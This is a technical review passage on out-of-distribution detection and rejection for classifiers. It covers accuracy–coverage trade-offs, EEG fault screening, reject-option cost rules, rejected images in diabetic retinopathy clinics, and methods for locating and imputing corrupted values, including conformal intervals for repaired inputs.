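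Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use the same labels to improve the score. They train a small neural network on the classifier's feature vectors to separate the labelled OOD inputs from stored clean ones. They retrain it after every 100 new OOD examples at first, and less often later. They reject a new version if it passes clearly fewer clean inputs than the old one. They set the threshold by the earlier method, with a slightly wider margin.

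On CIFAR-10, both methods kept the miss rate below 5% when the kinds of OOD input stayed the same. Retraining started more slowly because of the wider margin, but it eventually let more clean inputs through. When both methods began with a score based on the classifier's raw outputs, the improvement was over 40%.

Retraining can temporarily raise the miss rate when the OOD inputs change. When Yamada and colleagues switched from very unfamiliar images to ones that resembled the training data, the miss rate rose above 5% for a time. In another test, they replaced photographs of places with pictures of unfamiliar objects. The miss rate at first exceeded the limit by more with the retrained score than with the fixed one, because the retrained score had specialised in the old images. The retrained score recovered quickly and again let more clean inputs through than the fixed score.

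Both methods assume that the expert's labels are correct. In most of the experiments, one input in five was OOD. Yamada and colleagues tested only unseen classes, and they list noise and changes in resolution as open problems. Corrupted images are also difficult for the expert to label, because the expert has to decide whether a slightly blurred cat counts as OOD if the classifier can still recognise it.

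## Rejecting flagged inputs: the effect on accuracy and coverage

The simplest response to an alarm is to withhold the classifier's answer. This lowers coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and ideally raises accuracy on accepted inputs, the share of those answers that are correct. Neither number means much alone, because a system can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest inputs.

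### When rejection raises accuracy

Suppose the classifier would get a share $a$ of all inputs right. The screen rejects a share $r$ of the inputs, and the classifier would have got a share $a_r$ of those right. The accuracy on accepted inputs is then

$$\frac{a-r\,a_r}{1-r}=a+\frac{r}{1-r}\,(a-a_r).$$

Rejecting flagged inputs raises accuracy only if the classifier would have done worse on them than on the rest. Suppose it gets 80% of all inputs right, and a fifth of the inputs are flagged. If it gets only 40% of the flagged inputs right, rejecting them raises accuracy on the remaining inputs to 90%. If it gets 80% of them right, rejecting them leaves accuracy at 80% and reduces coverage by a fifth.

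An operator can see the trade-off by plotting accuracy on accepted inputs against coverage. At the right-hand end of the curve, where coverage is 100%, accuracy is the classifier's ordinary accuracy. Lowering the threshold rejects more inputs and moves the system to the left. A score that predicted errors perfectly would remove only wrong answers, so for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the curve would reach 100% accuracy at 80% coverage. A random score gives a flat line. Accuracy can also fall as coverage decreases, if the score flags inputs that the classifier handles unusually well.

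### A test on damaged brain recordings

OOD benchmarks consist mostly of unseen classes and rarely measure this trade-off for damaged inputs. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) measured it in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, using electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A recording fault does not change the patient's diagnosis, so the correct label is still known.

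Bomatter and Gouk's main dataset comes from a hospital at Temple University and has more than 2,300 participants. Neurologists labelled each recording normal or abnormal. Bomatter and Gouk cut the 19-channel recordings into two-second segments and trained a classifier to predict the label from a segment. No participant appeared in both the training and test sets. They then made damaged copies of the test segments to imitate real mistakes, such as plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets or feeding the classifier data with the wrong sampling rate.

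The comparison covered several anomaly scores, including the classifier's top probability and the Mahalanobis distance. The most successful score, Signal in the Noise, uses a second network that learns without labels to turn random noise into realistic EEG. Running this process backwards on a normal segment gives something close to the Gaussian noise used in training, while a damaged segment gives noise with the wrong statistical properties. The score measures that deviation. Bomatter and Gouk helped to develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

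The table gives the AUROC for telling damaged segments from clean ones:

| Simulated fault | Top probability | Mahalanobis | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 readings per second instead of 100 | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.583 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.517 | 0.851 | 0.998 |
| Activity below 8 Hz filtered out | 0.446 | 0.285 | 0.872 |
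| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.990 |

The top probability is close to useless here. On segments with the wrong sampling rate it is worse than chance, because the classifier tends to be more confident about them than about clean ones. The Mahalanobis distance detects shuffled channels and a changed reference, but it makes segments without slow activity look more normal than clean ones. The cause may be short feature vectors, as it is for black frames, because filtering removes part of the signal and Bomatter and Gouk's procedure does not normalise the feature vectors.

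A generative network does not solve the problem by itself. Another score, the probability that the network assigns to a segment, had an AUROC of 0.016 when activity above 15 Hz was missing, so it almost always rated damaged segments as more normal than clean ones. The segments with the highest probability were completely flat.

Signal in the Noise beat the classifier-based scores with as few as 125 training segments from 25 people. Adding segments from new people helped more than adding the same number from people already in the training set.

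### Accuracy and coverage with half the inputs damaged

Bomatter and Gouk then used the scores to reject inputs. They set the threshold for Signal in the Noise on clean validation data, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the confidence test, they converted the top probability into an estimated chance of being right and rejected segments below 60%. They ran both tests on the clean test set alone and on the clean set plus a copy of each segment to which the 200 Hz sampling fault had been added.

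| Rule | Clean only: coverage | Clean only: accuracy | Half damaged: coverage | Half damaged: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The damage lowered accuracy by 13 points, and the screen in Signal in the Noise restored it. Coverage was only 49.5%, but half of the inputs were damaged. From the two coverage figures, we can infer that the screen accepted 98.5% of clean segments and about 0.5% of damaged ones.

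By the same calculation, the confidence test kept 88% of clean segments and 90% of damaged ones. It rejected more than a tenth of the mixture, but accuracy was still below 70% because it removed a larger share of the clean segments than of the damaged ones. The classifier got about 54.5% of the damaged segments right, barely better than guessing between two labels.

On clean data, though, confidence was the more useful of the two scores. The classifier would have been right on only about 56% of the clean segments that the confidence test rejected. Signal in the Noise does little to identify which familiar recordings are hard to classify, apart from the most extreme 1%. The confidence test also misses some errors, since accuracy drops again among the segments with the very highest confidence. Bomatter and Gouk conclude that the two scores measure different things and that a system should use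 both. A second dataset, with diagnoses of dementia and mild cognitive impairment, gave broadly similar results.

The screen flagged 1.5% of clean segments instead of the intended 1%. That is 50% more false alarms than intended, though Bomatter and Gouk consider the rate close to the target. Segments from one person, like frames from one video, are not independent, which may explain the excess.

### The same rules with 1% of inputs damaged

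Few hospitals would run a classifier on recordings of which half are damaged. If only 1% were damaged, the error and coverage rates above would give these results for 10,000 segments:

| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 80.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Signal in the Noise | 97.5% | 80.8% | about 100 | about 145 |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.5% | about 520 | about 665 |
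| Both | 86.0% | 84.1% | about 610 | about 790 |

Signal in the Noise now raises accuracy by only about half a point. It still catches nearly every damaged segment, but there are only 100 of them, and the classifier would have got more than half of those right by chance. About 60% of the segments it rejects are clean. Rejecting low-confidence inputs, which barely helped with the damaged segments, now raises accuracy more, because most of the remaining errors are on clean recordings.

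Faults tend to occur together, which is a better reason to screen for rare ones than the effect on average accuracy. If a technician enters the wrong sampling rate, every recording from that machine is damaged until somebody notices, and the patients on that machine get answers that are little better than chance.

Every rule in the table also discards more right answers than wrong ones. All three rules avoid about 0.4 wrong answers per rejection, so rejecting inputs is worthwhile only if a rejection is less than about 0.4 times as bad as a wrong answer. That might be true if a rejection leads to a quick look by a technician, but it might not be if the patient needs a second hospital visit.

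### The best rule for two kinds of rejection

A system may have to reject an input because it is unfamiliar, or because it is familiar but hard to classify. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best way to weigh these two reasons against each other. For an in-distribution input, they assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of $c_F$ to a rejection. For an OOD input, the loss from answering is $c_M$ higher than the loss from rejecting. As before, π is the share of inputs that are OOD.

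For each input $x$, the rule uses the probability $e(x)$ that the classifier's answer is wrong if the input is in-distribution. It also uses the likelihood ratio $L(x)$, which is how many times as common such an input is among OOD inputs as among in-distribution ones.

In-distribution inputs like $x$ arrive in proportion to $1-\pi$, and OOD inputs like it in proportion to $\pi L(x)$. Answering instead of rejecting changes the cost by $e(x)-c_F$ for the in-distribution inputs and adds $c_M$ for the OOD ones. The system should reject the input if the total change is positive:

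$$(1-\pi)\,(e(x)-c_F)+\pi\,L(x)\,c_M>0.$$

Dividing by $1-\pi$ and rearranging gives the rule:

$$e(x)+c_M\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,L(x)>c_F.$$

If there are no OOD inputs, only $e(x)$ remains, and the system rejects an input when the classifier's chance of error on it exceeds the cost of rejection, a rule Chow published in 1970. If the classifier never errs on in-distribution inputs, only $L(x)$ remains, which gives the earlier cost rule for anomaly thresholds.

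For example, suppose rejecting an in-distribution input is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer ($c_F$ = 0.2) and $c_M$ is 1. The table shows the left-hand side of the rule for four invented inputs. The system rejects an input if this value is above 0.2.

| Input | $e(x)$ | $L(x)$ | 1% of inputs OOD | 0.1% of inputs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 1 | 0.06, answer | 0.05, answer |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 25% | 0.5 | 0.26, reject | 0.25, reject |
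| Clear label but unfamiliar | 1% | 50 | 0.52, reject | 0.06, answer |
| Somewhat ambiguous and unfamiliar | 12% | 10 | 0.22, reject | 0.13, answer |

When 1% of inputs are OOD, the system should reject the last input because its two terms, 0.12 and 0.10, add up to more than 0.2. A system that compared each term separately with 0.2 would answer it. When only 0.1% of inputs are OOD, the system should answer even the input that is 50 times as common among OOD inputs as among in-distribution inputs.

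Operators often can't put numbers on these costs, so Franc and colleagues also consider operators who limit the false-alarm and miss rates and, within those limits, want the fewest errors on accepted in-distribution inputs. The best rule still compares a weighted sum of $e(x)$ and $L(x)$ with a threshold, and only the weight and threshold change.

They illustrate this with artificial data whose distributions they know exactly. They allowed a false-alarm rate of at most 30% and a miss rate of at most 20%. Rejecting by $e(x)$ alone could not meet these limits. With $L(x)$ alone, the classifier was wrong on 15.7% of the in-distribution inputs it accepted, and with the best weighted sum of the two scores it was wrong on 13.3%. A sum with a fixed, imperfect weight had a lower AUROC than $L(x)$ alone (0.86 against 0.88), but its error rate was also lower, at 14.3%. Choosing the score with the higher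 AUROC can therefore produce a less accurate system.

The improvement on real photographs was tiny. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 pictures as OOD inputs, adding the nearest-neighbour distance to the top probability lowered the error on accepted pictures from 0.676% to 0.652%, or about two fewer mistakes per 8,000 pictures. This agrees with the theory, but by itself it would hardly justify using a second score.

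### Estimating the rule from data

The rule is difficult to use because $L(x)$ depends on OOD inputs that the operator may never have seen. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no method can reliably learn the best rule from in-distribution data alone without assumptions about the data. The same clean examples are compatible with many different faults, each of which would require rejecting different inputs. An anomaly score such as the Mahalanobis distance is a substitute for $L(x)$, and it works only to the extent that the real faults lie where the score is high.

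Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at essentially the same rule in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They describe it as a confidence threshold that varies by input. The more an input looks OOD, the more confident the classifier must be to answer. A fixed confidence threshold can be arbitrarily bad, because the classifier can be confident about the label of an input that is almost certainly OOD.

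The simpler method from Narasimhan and colleagues inserts existing scores into the rule. They measured the average risk over all coverage levels, counting an accepted OOD input as three times as bad as a wrong answer. Half of the test inputs were OOD. On ImageNet they combined the top probability with a score for the part of the feature vector outside the training data's main directions. This lowered the risk on five of eight OOD sets, for example from 0.241 to 0.145 on pictures of celebrities, and raised it on the other three. When they used the size of the feature vector as the anomaly score instead, the combined rule did worse than confidence alone on all eight sets. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the worse results to weak anomaly scores. The optimal formula evidently does not protect against a bad estimate of $L(x)$, so an operator who adds a second score without testing it can increase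 the risk.

Their other method estimates $L(x)$ from unlabelled inputs recorded while the system is in use:

1. Train the classifier with an additional output that tries to tell the original training data from the recorded inputs.
2. Use a small set of inputs known to be clean to estimate what share of the recorded inputs are in-distribution.
3. Correct the additional output for that share, which gives an estimate of $L(x)$.

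Even when only a tenth of the recorded inputs were OOD, the learned estimate lowered the risk for a CIFAR-100 classifier from 0.338 to 0.199 on photographs of places. However, those recorded OOD inputs were of the same kind as the OOD inputs used for testing. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained the estimate on random web images and tested it on house numbers, the risk was 0.289, compared with 0.205 for the simpler method, which used no OOD inputs in training.

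Franc and colleagues (2024) also learn $L(x)$ from a mixture of recorded inputs and report much lower risk than with any existing anomaly score. Their measure averages the error rate and the miss rate over all levels of coverage. On ImageNet with NINCO photographs as OOD inputs, it was 13.6% with confidence alone, 13.4% with the best weighted sum of confidence and an existing anomaly score, and 7.4% with the learned $L(x)$. Here too, the recorded OOD inputs came from the same collection as the test inputs. Learning from recorded data therefore works well for recurring faults, but an operator still needs a general anomaly score for new ones.

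### Using two separate thresholds

A simpler way to combine two scores is to give each its own threshold and accept only inputs that pass both, as Bomatter and Gouk did. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose measuring the risk of such systems by the errors among accepted inputs, counting both OOD inputs and misclassified in-distribution inputs. At each level of coverage, they take the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk, then average that risk over all levels. They define coverage as the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, so rejecting an OOD input doesn't reduce it.

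On ImageNet, rejecting inputs by confidence alone gave an average risk of 24.1% when the OOD images resembled the training classes and 9.8% when they were very different. Adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered these figures to 22.6% and 7.7%, the best result of all the scores tested. These are relative reductions of 6% and 21%.

These figures are optimistic because the calculation uses the thresholds that work best on the test data. Adding a score can then never make the result worse, since its threshold can be set to reject nothing. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer test, in which they chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 pictures as OOD inputs and then tested them on handwritten digits. They measured performance with the F1 score (higher is better), which combines the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution and correctly classified with the share of in-distribution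 inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

| Rule | Thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 | Thresholds chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Anomaly score only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores was still 1.6 points better than using confidence alone. But the two-score system lost 5.9 points because its thresholds were chosen for the wrong kind of OOD input, so getting the thresholds right mattered more than adding the second score.

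Improving the classifier can also reduce risk as much as adding a second score. Li, Sha and colleagues changed how they trained a CIFAR-100 classifier, mainly by distorting the training images more strongly and averaging the network's weights. With confidence as the only score, the average risk fell from 20.2% to 17.3% for similar OOD images and from 36.8% to 31.4% for very different ones. Keeping the standard training and adding the best second score for each case lowered the risk to 19.6% and 31.3%.

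### Damaged inputs that the classifier gets right

The cost rule above assumes that answering an OOD input always does the same harm, which is reasonable for an unseen class but not for a corrupted input that the classifier may still get right. If every rejection does the same harm, the system should reject an input when the chance of a wrong answer is higher than the harm of a rejection divided by the harm of an error. That chance is 100% for an unseen class, about 45% for the EEG segments with the wrong sampling rate and about 20% for the average clean segment. An operator who considers a rejection half as harmful as an error should therefore reject the unseen class but, on this calculation, answer the corrupted EEG segments.

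Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, train a simple linear detector to separate inputs that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, whether through corruption, an unseen class, deliberate manipulation or an ordinary mistake. They leave corrupted images that the classifier labels correctly out of the training data, because they do not want a detector to remove these. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on ImageNet. But the correctly labelled examples were all clean images, so the detector could have learned to recognise blur instead of errors, and these figures do not show whether it would accept a blurred image that the classifier labels correctly.

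Rejecting inputs from unfamiliar people can also discard correct answers. In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on one person's EEG to tell whether that person was imagining moving their left or right hand, then tested it on eight other people. Signal in the Noise correctly marked all eight as different from the training person. Accuracy was much lower for six of them, so rejecting their inputs would have helped. The classifier did better on the other two than on the person it was trained on, so rejecting their inputs would have lost correct answers. The top probability was highest for these two people, but third-highest for someone on whom the classifier did worse than chance.

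An operator who can simulate the likely faults can check how accuracy changes with anomaly score before choosing a threshold. Bomatter and Gouk sort labelled inputs by anomaly score, divide them into groups and measure the classifier's accuracy in each group. The operator can then set the threshold at the score where accuracy falls below an acceptable level, which may be well above the score at which an input first looks unusual.

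### The cost of refused images in eye clinics

Rejecting an input leaves work for someone else. Google developed a classifier that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used the classifier. They found that clinic conditions affected its performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

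Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the system rejected over a fifth of the images. The classifier was trained on high-resolution photographs, but nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to come back, which was hard for those who could not take another day off work or easily reach the clinic. Slow internet connections also caused delays, as each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

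None of this affects accuracy on accepted images, which can be high even when a fifth of the images get no answer. In the cost rule, this belongs in $c_F$, along with the chance that a patient never returns. Published results often leave it out. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a survey in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images (those too poor to assess) when reporting how well AI screening worked.

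Another Thai programme sent such patients to a specialist instead. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The programme referred 2,412 (31.5%) for retinal disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, and specialists also checked every image. Referring these patients avoids sending anyone home without an answer, but every unnecessary refusal adds to the specialists' workload.

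A screen that refuses almost nothing lets unusable inputs through to the classifier. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an AI system and human graders assessed images of 686 eyes at a community health centre in Moga, India. The graders considered 50 eyes ungradable. The AI system rejected only four of these and none of the others, so it had no false alarms but a miss rate of 92%. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens and blur the photograph, and the AI system rejected none of those 21. Rejecting them could have led to examinations that found the cataracts, so in this setting a bad image is also a reason to see a doctor.

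The easiest response to a poor image is usually to take another while the patient is still there. The system in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, can alert the technician to a poor image and prompt a retake, although the researchers did not use this function. A retake is a quick fix if the cause was a blink or bad lighting, but it won't help if the cause is in the eye.

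*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, which did not involve AI, followed 3,567 people whose first images in the national screening programme were ungradable. At the next screening, 28.4% had ungradable images again, 61.6% had no retinopathy and 10.0% had it. People with ungradable images had a mean age of 72 and were older than those screened successfully, so a rule that asks them to return for another photograph puts most of the burden on elderly patients. When the Scottish programme cannot get a usable photograph, it examines the eye directly with a slit lamp, a microscope with a bright, narrow beam.

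## Locating and replacing corrupted values instead of rejecting the input

Rejecting an input discards its good values along with the bad ones. Suppose an input has 15 sensor readings, each with an independent 5% chance of being corrupted. A screen that rejected every input with at least one corrupted reading would reject 54% of inputs (1 − 0.95¹⁵), although 95% of the readings are sound. Imputation instead replaces the corrupted values with estimates made from the remaining values and clean reference data, so that the classifier can still answer.

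Replacing corrupted values requires locating them, and an anomaly score for the whole input doesn't show where they are. Some are easy to locate, such as the empty field a disconnected sensor returns. But a faulty sensor usually returns an ordinary-looking number, and a hand in front of a lens produces ordinary pixels. Smoothing the whole input removes the need to locate the damage, but it also alters the undamaged values.

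False alarms can also be harder to notice when a system repairs inputs instead of rejecting them, because the classifier still returns an answer after good data has been overwritten with estimates. The harm is greatest when an unusual value is real. For example, if a patient's temperature of 41°C looks like a sensor fault and the system replaces it with 37°C, the classifier receives a normal temperature for a patient with a high fever.

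### Testing halves, and halves of halves

*Data Imputation through the Identification of Local Anomalies* (Ozkan, Pelvan and Kozat, 2014) describes an early method that both detects and replaces corrupted values. It needs clean reference examples but no labels, and no assumption about how the clean data are distributed. It does assume that the corruption overwrites one or more stretches of neighbouring values with numbers unrelated to the originals.

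The basic test is a nearest-neighbour test on one part of the input, such as the first half of the readings. Using only the readings in that part, it measures the distance to the K-th closest reference example, then finds the share of reference examples whose own K-th neighbour is at least as far away. If that share is at most τ, the test flags the part. The share is almost the conformal p-value, which adds one to both the count and the total, so τ is roughly the false-alarm rate of a single test.

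The method tests the whole input, then its two halves, then the halves of those halves, down to a chosen depth. At each part it compares the part's own result with the results of its two halves:

| Part | Its two halves | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Both flagged | Replaces the whole part |
| Flagged | Neither flagged | Dismisses the alarm and stops searching there |
| Flagged | One flagged | Searches both halves further |
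| Not flagged | Any result | Searches both halves further |

There are two exceptions. First, the method never replaces the whole input, because it would have no good values to work from. If both halves are flagged, it keeps searching. Second, when it reaches the smallest parts, it replaces any that are flagged, unless the larger part containing them was dismissed.

Suppose an input has eight readings, and the fifth and sixth are corrupted. The method flags the whole input, then tests each half. The first half passes and the second does not, so the method tests the second half in pairs. It flags readings 5 and 6 together, while 7 and 8 pass. It then tests readings 5 and 6 separately and flags each one, which matches the first row of the table, and replaces both.

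The second row is meant to remove false alarms. If a part looks odd but both of its halves look normal, only the combination is odd, and Ozkan and colleagues treat the input as rare but undamaged. They count a stretch as corrupted only if every piece of it looks damaged. This is reasonable for a blocked lens or a burst of noise, but less so for two EEG electrodes plugged into each other's sockets, since each channel may look normal by itself.

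### A distance that ignores the largest deviations

With ordinary distance, one wildly wrong reading can make every part that contains it look anomalous, including parts that are mostly sound. Ozkan and colleagues therefore sort the differences between two examples by size and leave out the largest. If a part has $d$ readings and the method keeps a fraction α of them, the distance is

$$h_\alpha(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor \alpha d\rfloor}\delta_{(i)}^2},$$

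where $\delta_{(1)}\le\delta_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the sorted differences and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose two examples differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 5 in four readings. Their ordinary distance is 5.01. With α = 0.75, the method drops the largest difference, and the distance falls to 0.3. If two of the four readings were off by 5, one of them would remain in the sum and the distance would again be about 5. So the method flags a part only when more than a quarter of its readings are corrupted, and it can't flag a single bad reading until the search reaches a small enough part.

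In their tests, a lower α located the damage better but made the replacements worse, because the method then chose its reference examples based on fewer readings. They recommend an α between 0.5 and 0.75.

### Copying the replacement from a clean example

Once the method has decided to replace a part, it looks at the other half of the same parent. In the example above, it uses readings 7 and 8 to replace 5 and 6:

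1. Find the K reference examples whose readings 7 and 8 are closest to the input's.
2. For each of them, take the share computed earlier for readings 5 to 8 together. A high share means that the combination is typical of the clean data.
3. Copy readings 5 and 6 from the example with the highest share.

Copying one example ensures that the replacement values come from something real, which averaging does not. If half of the candidates have a dark stroke on the left and the other half have it on the right, their average is a grey smear that occurs in no real picture. But the copying method ignores everything outside the neighbouring part, even if a distant reading would be a better guide.

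### From a rate per test to an overall rate

A clean input goes through many tests, and a false alarm in any of several can lead to an unnecessary replacement. With two levels of splitting there are seven tests: one on the whole input, two on the halves and four on the quarters. The tests overlap, so adding their false-alarm rates does not give the overall rate.

Ozkan and colleagues describe the overlap with a dependence θ between 0 and 1. Given the result for a part, each of its halves repeats that result with probability θ, and otherwise gets an independent result with false-alarm rate τ. The chance that a half is flagged is therefore

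$$a=\theta+(1-\theta)\tau \ \text{ if its parent is flagged},\qquad b=(1-\theta)\tau \ \text{ if it is not}.$$

With τ = 1% and θ = 0.75, $a$ is 75.25% and $b$ is 0.25%. For a tree two levels deep, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At the level of the halves, nothing is replaced only if both quarters pass. The chance is 0.2475² = 6.1% below a flagged half and 0.9975² = 99.5% below an unflagged one.
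2. Suppose the whole input passes its test, as 99% of clean inputs do. Each half then avoids any replacement with probability 0.9975 × 0.9950 + 0.0025 × 0.0613 = 99.27%. The chance for both halves is the square of this, 98.54%.
3. Suppose the whole input is flagged. The search ends without a replacement if both halves pass (6.1%), if one half is flagged but nothing below either is replaced (2.3%), or if both are flagged and nothing below them is replaced (0.2%). The total is 8.6%.
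4. The overall chance of leaving a clean input alone is 0.99 × 98.54% + 0.01 × 8.6% = 97.64%.

The overall false-alarm rate is thus 2.36%, more than twice the rate of a single test. As it should, this falls between the 1% rate we would get if θ were 1 and all the results agreed, and the rate of about 3.9% if θ were 0 and the four quarters raised alarms independently.

Deeper trees repeat the second step and a version of the third. Let $P_i$ be the chance that nothing is replaced below a flagged part at level $i$, and $Q_i$ the same chance below an unflagged part. Then

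$$P_i=(1-a)^2+2a(1-a)\,P_{i+1}Q_{i+1},\qquad Q_i=\big(b\,P_{i+1}+(1-b)\,Q_{i+1}\big)^2.$$

At the last level above the smallest parts, the values are $(1-a)^2$ and $(1-b)^2$. For the whole input, $P_0$ has an extra term $a^2P_1^2$, because the method keeps searching when both halves are flagged. The rate grows quickly with depth:

| Levels of splitting | Possible tests | Overall false-alarm rate at 1% per test |
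|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 31 | 7.8% |
| 6 | 127 | 26.8% |

Locating small faults requires a deep tree, which in turn requires very strict tests. By the same recursion, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% with six levels requires a rate of about 0.03% per test. Each test ranks the input against clean examples, so it needs about 3,100 of them to reach that rate.

The overall rate depends on θ, which varies with how closely the readings are related, so the rate is independent of the data only when θ is fixed, although Ozkan and colleagues call it independent without that condition. Values of θ from 0.75 to 0.8 matched the rates they measured on handwritten digits. An operator with other data can set τ without knowing θ by running the complete search on held-out clean inputs, counting how many it alters, and adjusting τ until that share is acceptable.

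### How much accuracy the repairs recovered

The digit test used 16 × 16 pixel pictures of the digits 0 and 1, with 1,500 for reference and 750 for testing. In about half of the test pictures, Ozkan and colleagues overwrote a square covering 10% to 50% of the area with random brightness values. A linear classifier's accuracy was 99.71% on the original pictures, 90.57% after the damage and 96.85% after the repairs.

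The repairs recovered a little over two-thirds of the lost accuracy, but the error rate after repair, 3.15%, was about eleven times the original 0.29%. Since half of the pictures were damaged, accuracy on the damaged ones must have been about 81% before repair and, if the repairs did no harm to clean pictures, about 94% after.

The method detected about 90% of the damaged pictures and located about 80% of the damaged pixels, but this required a tolerant threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 10% to 20%. At loose settings of τ, the method overwrote so many good pixels that the pictures ended up further from the originals than they were before the repair.

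On eleven other data sets, every test input had a damaged stretch covering 10% to 50% of its values. The tree method recovered between 13% and 77% of the lost accuracy. Ozkan and colleagues compared it with a cruder method that cuts every input into 4 or 16 fixed segments, tests each one and replaces any flagged segment with one from a nearest neighbour.

| Data set | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged | Loss recovered, tree | Loss recovered, 4 segments | Loss recovered, 16 segments |
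|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 88.7% | 62.6% | 77% | 54% | 65% |
| Breast cancer | 97.3% | 85.7% | 72% | 19% | 46% |
| Sonar | 75.5% | 70.4% | 40% | −26% | −38% |
| G241c | 87.4% | 76.0% | 13% | −13% | 32% |
| G241n | 85.6% | 77.5% | 18% | −19% | 35% |

The Sonar figures are very uncertain, because the damage lowered accuracy by only five points and the recovered shares have standard errors of 17 to 37 percentage points. The harm on G241c and G241n is better established, at more than twice the standard error. With fixed segments, the method overwrites many good values when a small fault falls in a large segment, and it bases replacements on damaged neighbours when the fault is large. Even so, 16 segments beat the tree on G241c and G241n, which shows that the tree is not always the better way to locate damage.

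Locating the corrupted values mattered more than the choice of replacement. When Ozkan and colleagues kept the tree but replaced those values with the nearest neighbour's, the results were about as good, and slightly better on Sonar.

The experiment favours repair in two ways. First, every test input in these eleven data sets was corrupted, so the recovered shares leave out the harm from false alarms. Second, the reference data were clean. When a random 5% of the reference examples were corrupted too, the tree method still improved accuracy on every data set, but its recovered share on Digit1 fell from 76% to 25%.

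### Prediction intervals that allow for the repair

Replacing a reading with an estimate makes the input look complete, but the model's usual error rate no longer applies to it. *Conformal Prediction with Cellwise Outliers* (Peng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Cellwise outliers are single damaged entries in otherwise sound table rows.

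A conformal prediction interval is the model's prediction plus or minus a margin. The operator measures the model's errors on a calibration set and chooses a margin at least as large as, for example, 90% of them. If the new input contains estimates in place of corrupted values and the calibration inputs do not, the calibration errors are too small, and the intervals are too narrow to reach the intended coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value.

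The remedy is to damage the calibration data in the same way:

1. Run a detector on the new input and list the values it flags.
2. Replace these values with estimates, such as each column's mean.
3. In every calibration example, replace the values in the same columns, along with any that the detector flags in that example.
4. Measure the model's errors on the altered calibration examples and set the margin from these.

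If the system has replaced an important reading, the interval widens because the calibration errors without that reading are large. The interval stays about the same if the reading hardly matters.

This procedure is slightly asymmetric. In a calibration example, it replaces the columns flagged in either that example or the new input, but in the new input it replaces only the columns flagged there. Peng and colleagues remove this asymmetry in a second version, which pairs the new input with each calibration example in turn and replaces the columns flagged in either of them in both. This version guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α when the operator aims for 1 − α, so the guarantee for a 90% target is 80%. The factor of two arises because each pair has its own set of replaced columns, so the errors no longer form a single ranked list. In the experiments, coverage was still close to the 90%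 target.

The guarantee also requires that the detector judge each value by itself and catch every corrupted one. Peng and colleagues prove that no useful general guarantee is possible without the second condition. Suppose the model adds twice a reading to its prediction, and the detector misses a fault in that reading. If the fault raises the reading by 1,000, the prediction is off by 2,000, and if it raises the reading by a million, the prediction is off by two million. The clean calibration examples contain no such errors, so no margin computed from them is wide enough for every possible fault.

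A missed corruption is therefore much worse than an unnecessary replacement, and the detector should be set to flag freely. In one simulation with 15 columns and 10% of values corrupted, Peng and colleagues varied the detector's threshold:

| Corrupted values caught | Detections that were false | Interval coverage, first version | Interval coverage, paired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.7% | 3.5% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
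| 99.2% | 34.0% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| 99.5% | 66.9% | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 79.3% | 90.9% | 90.4% |

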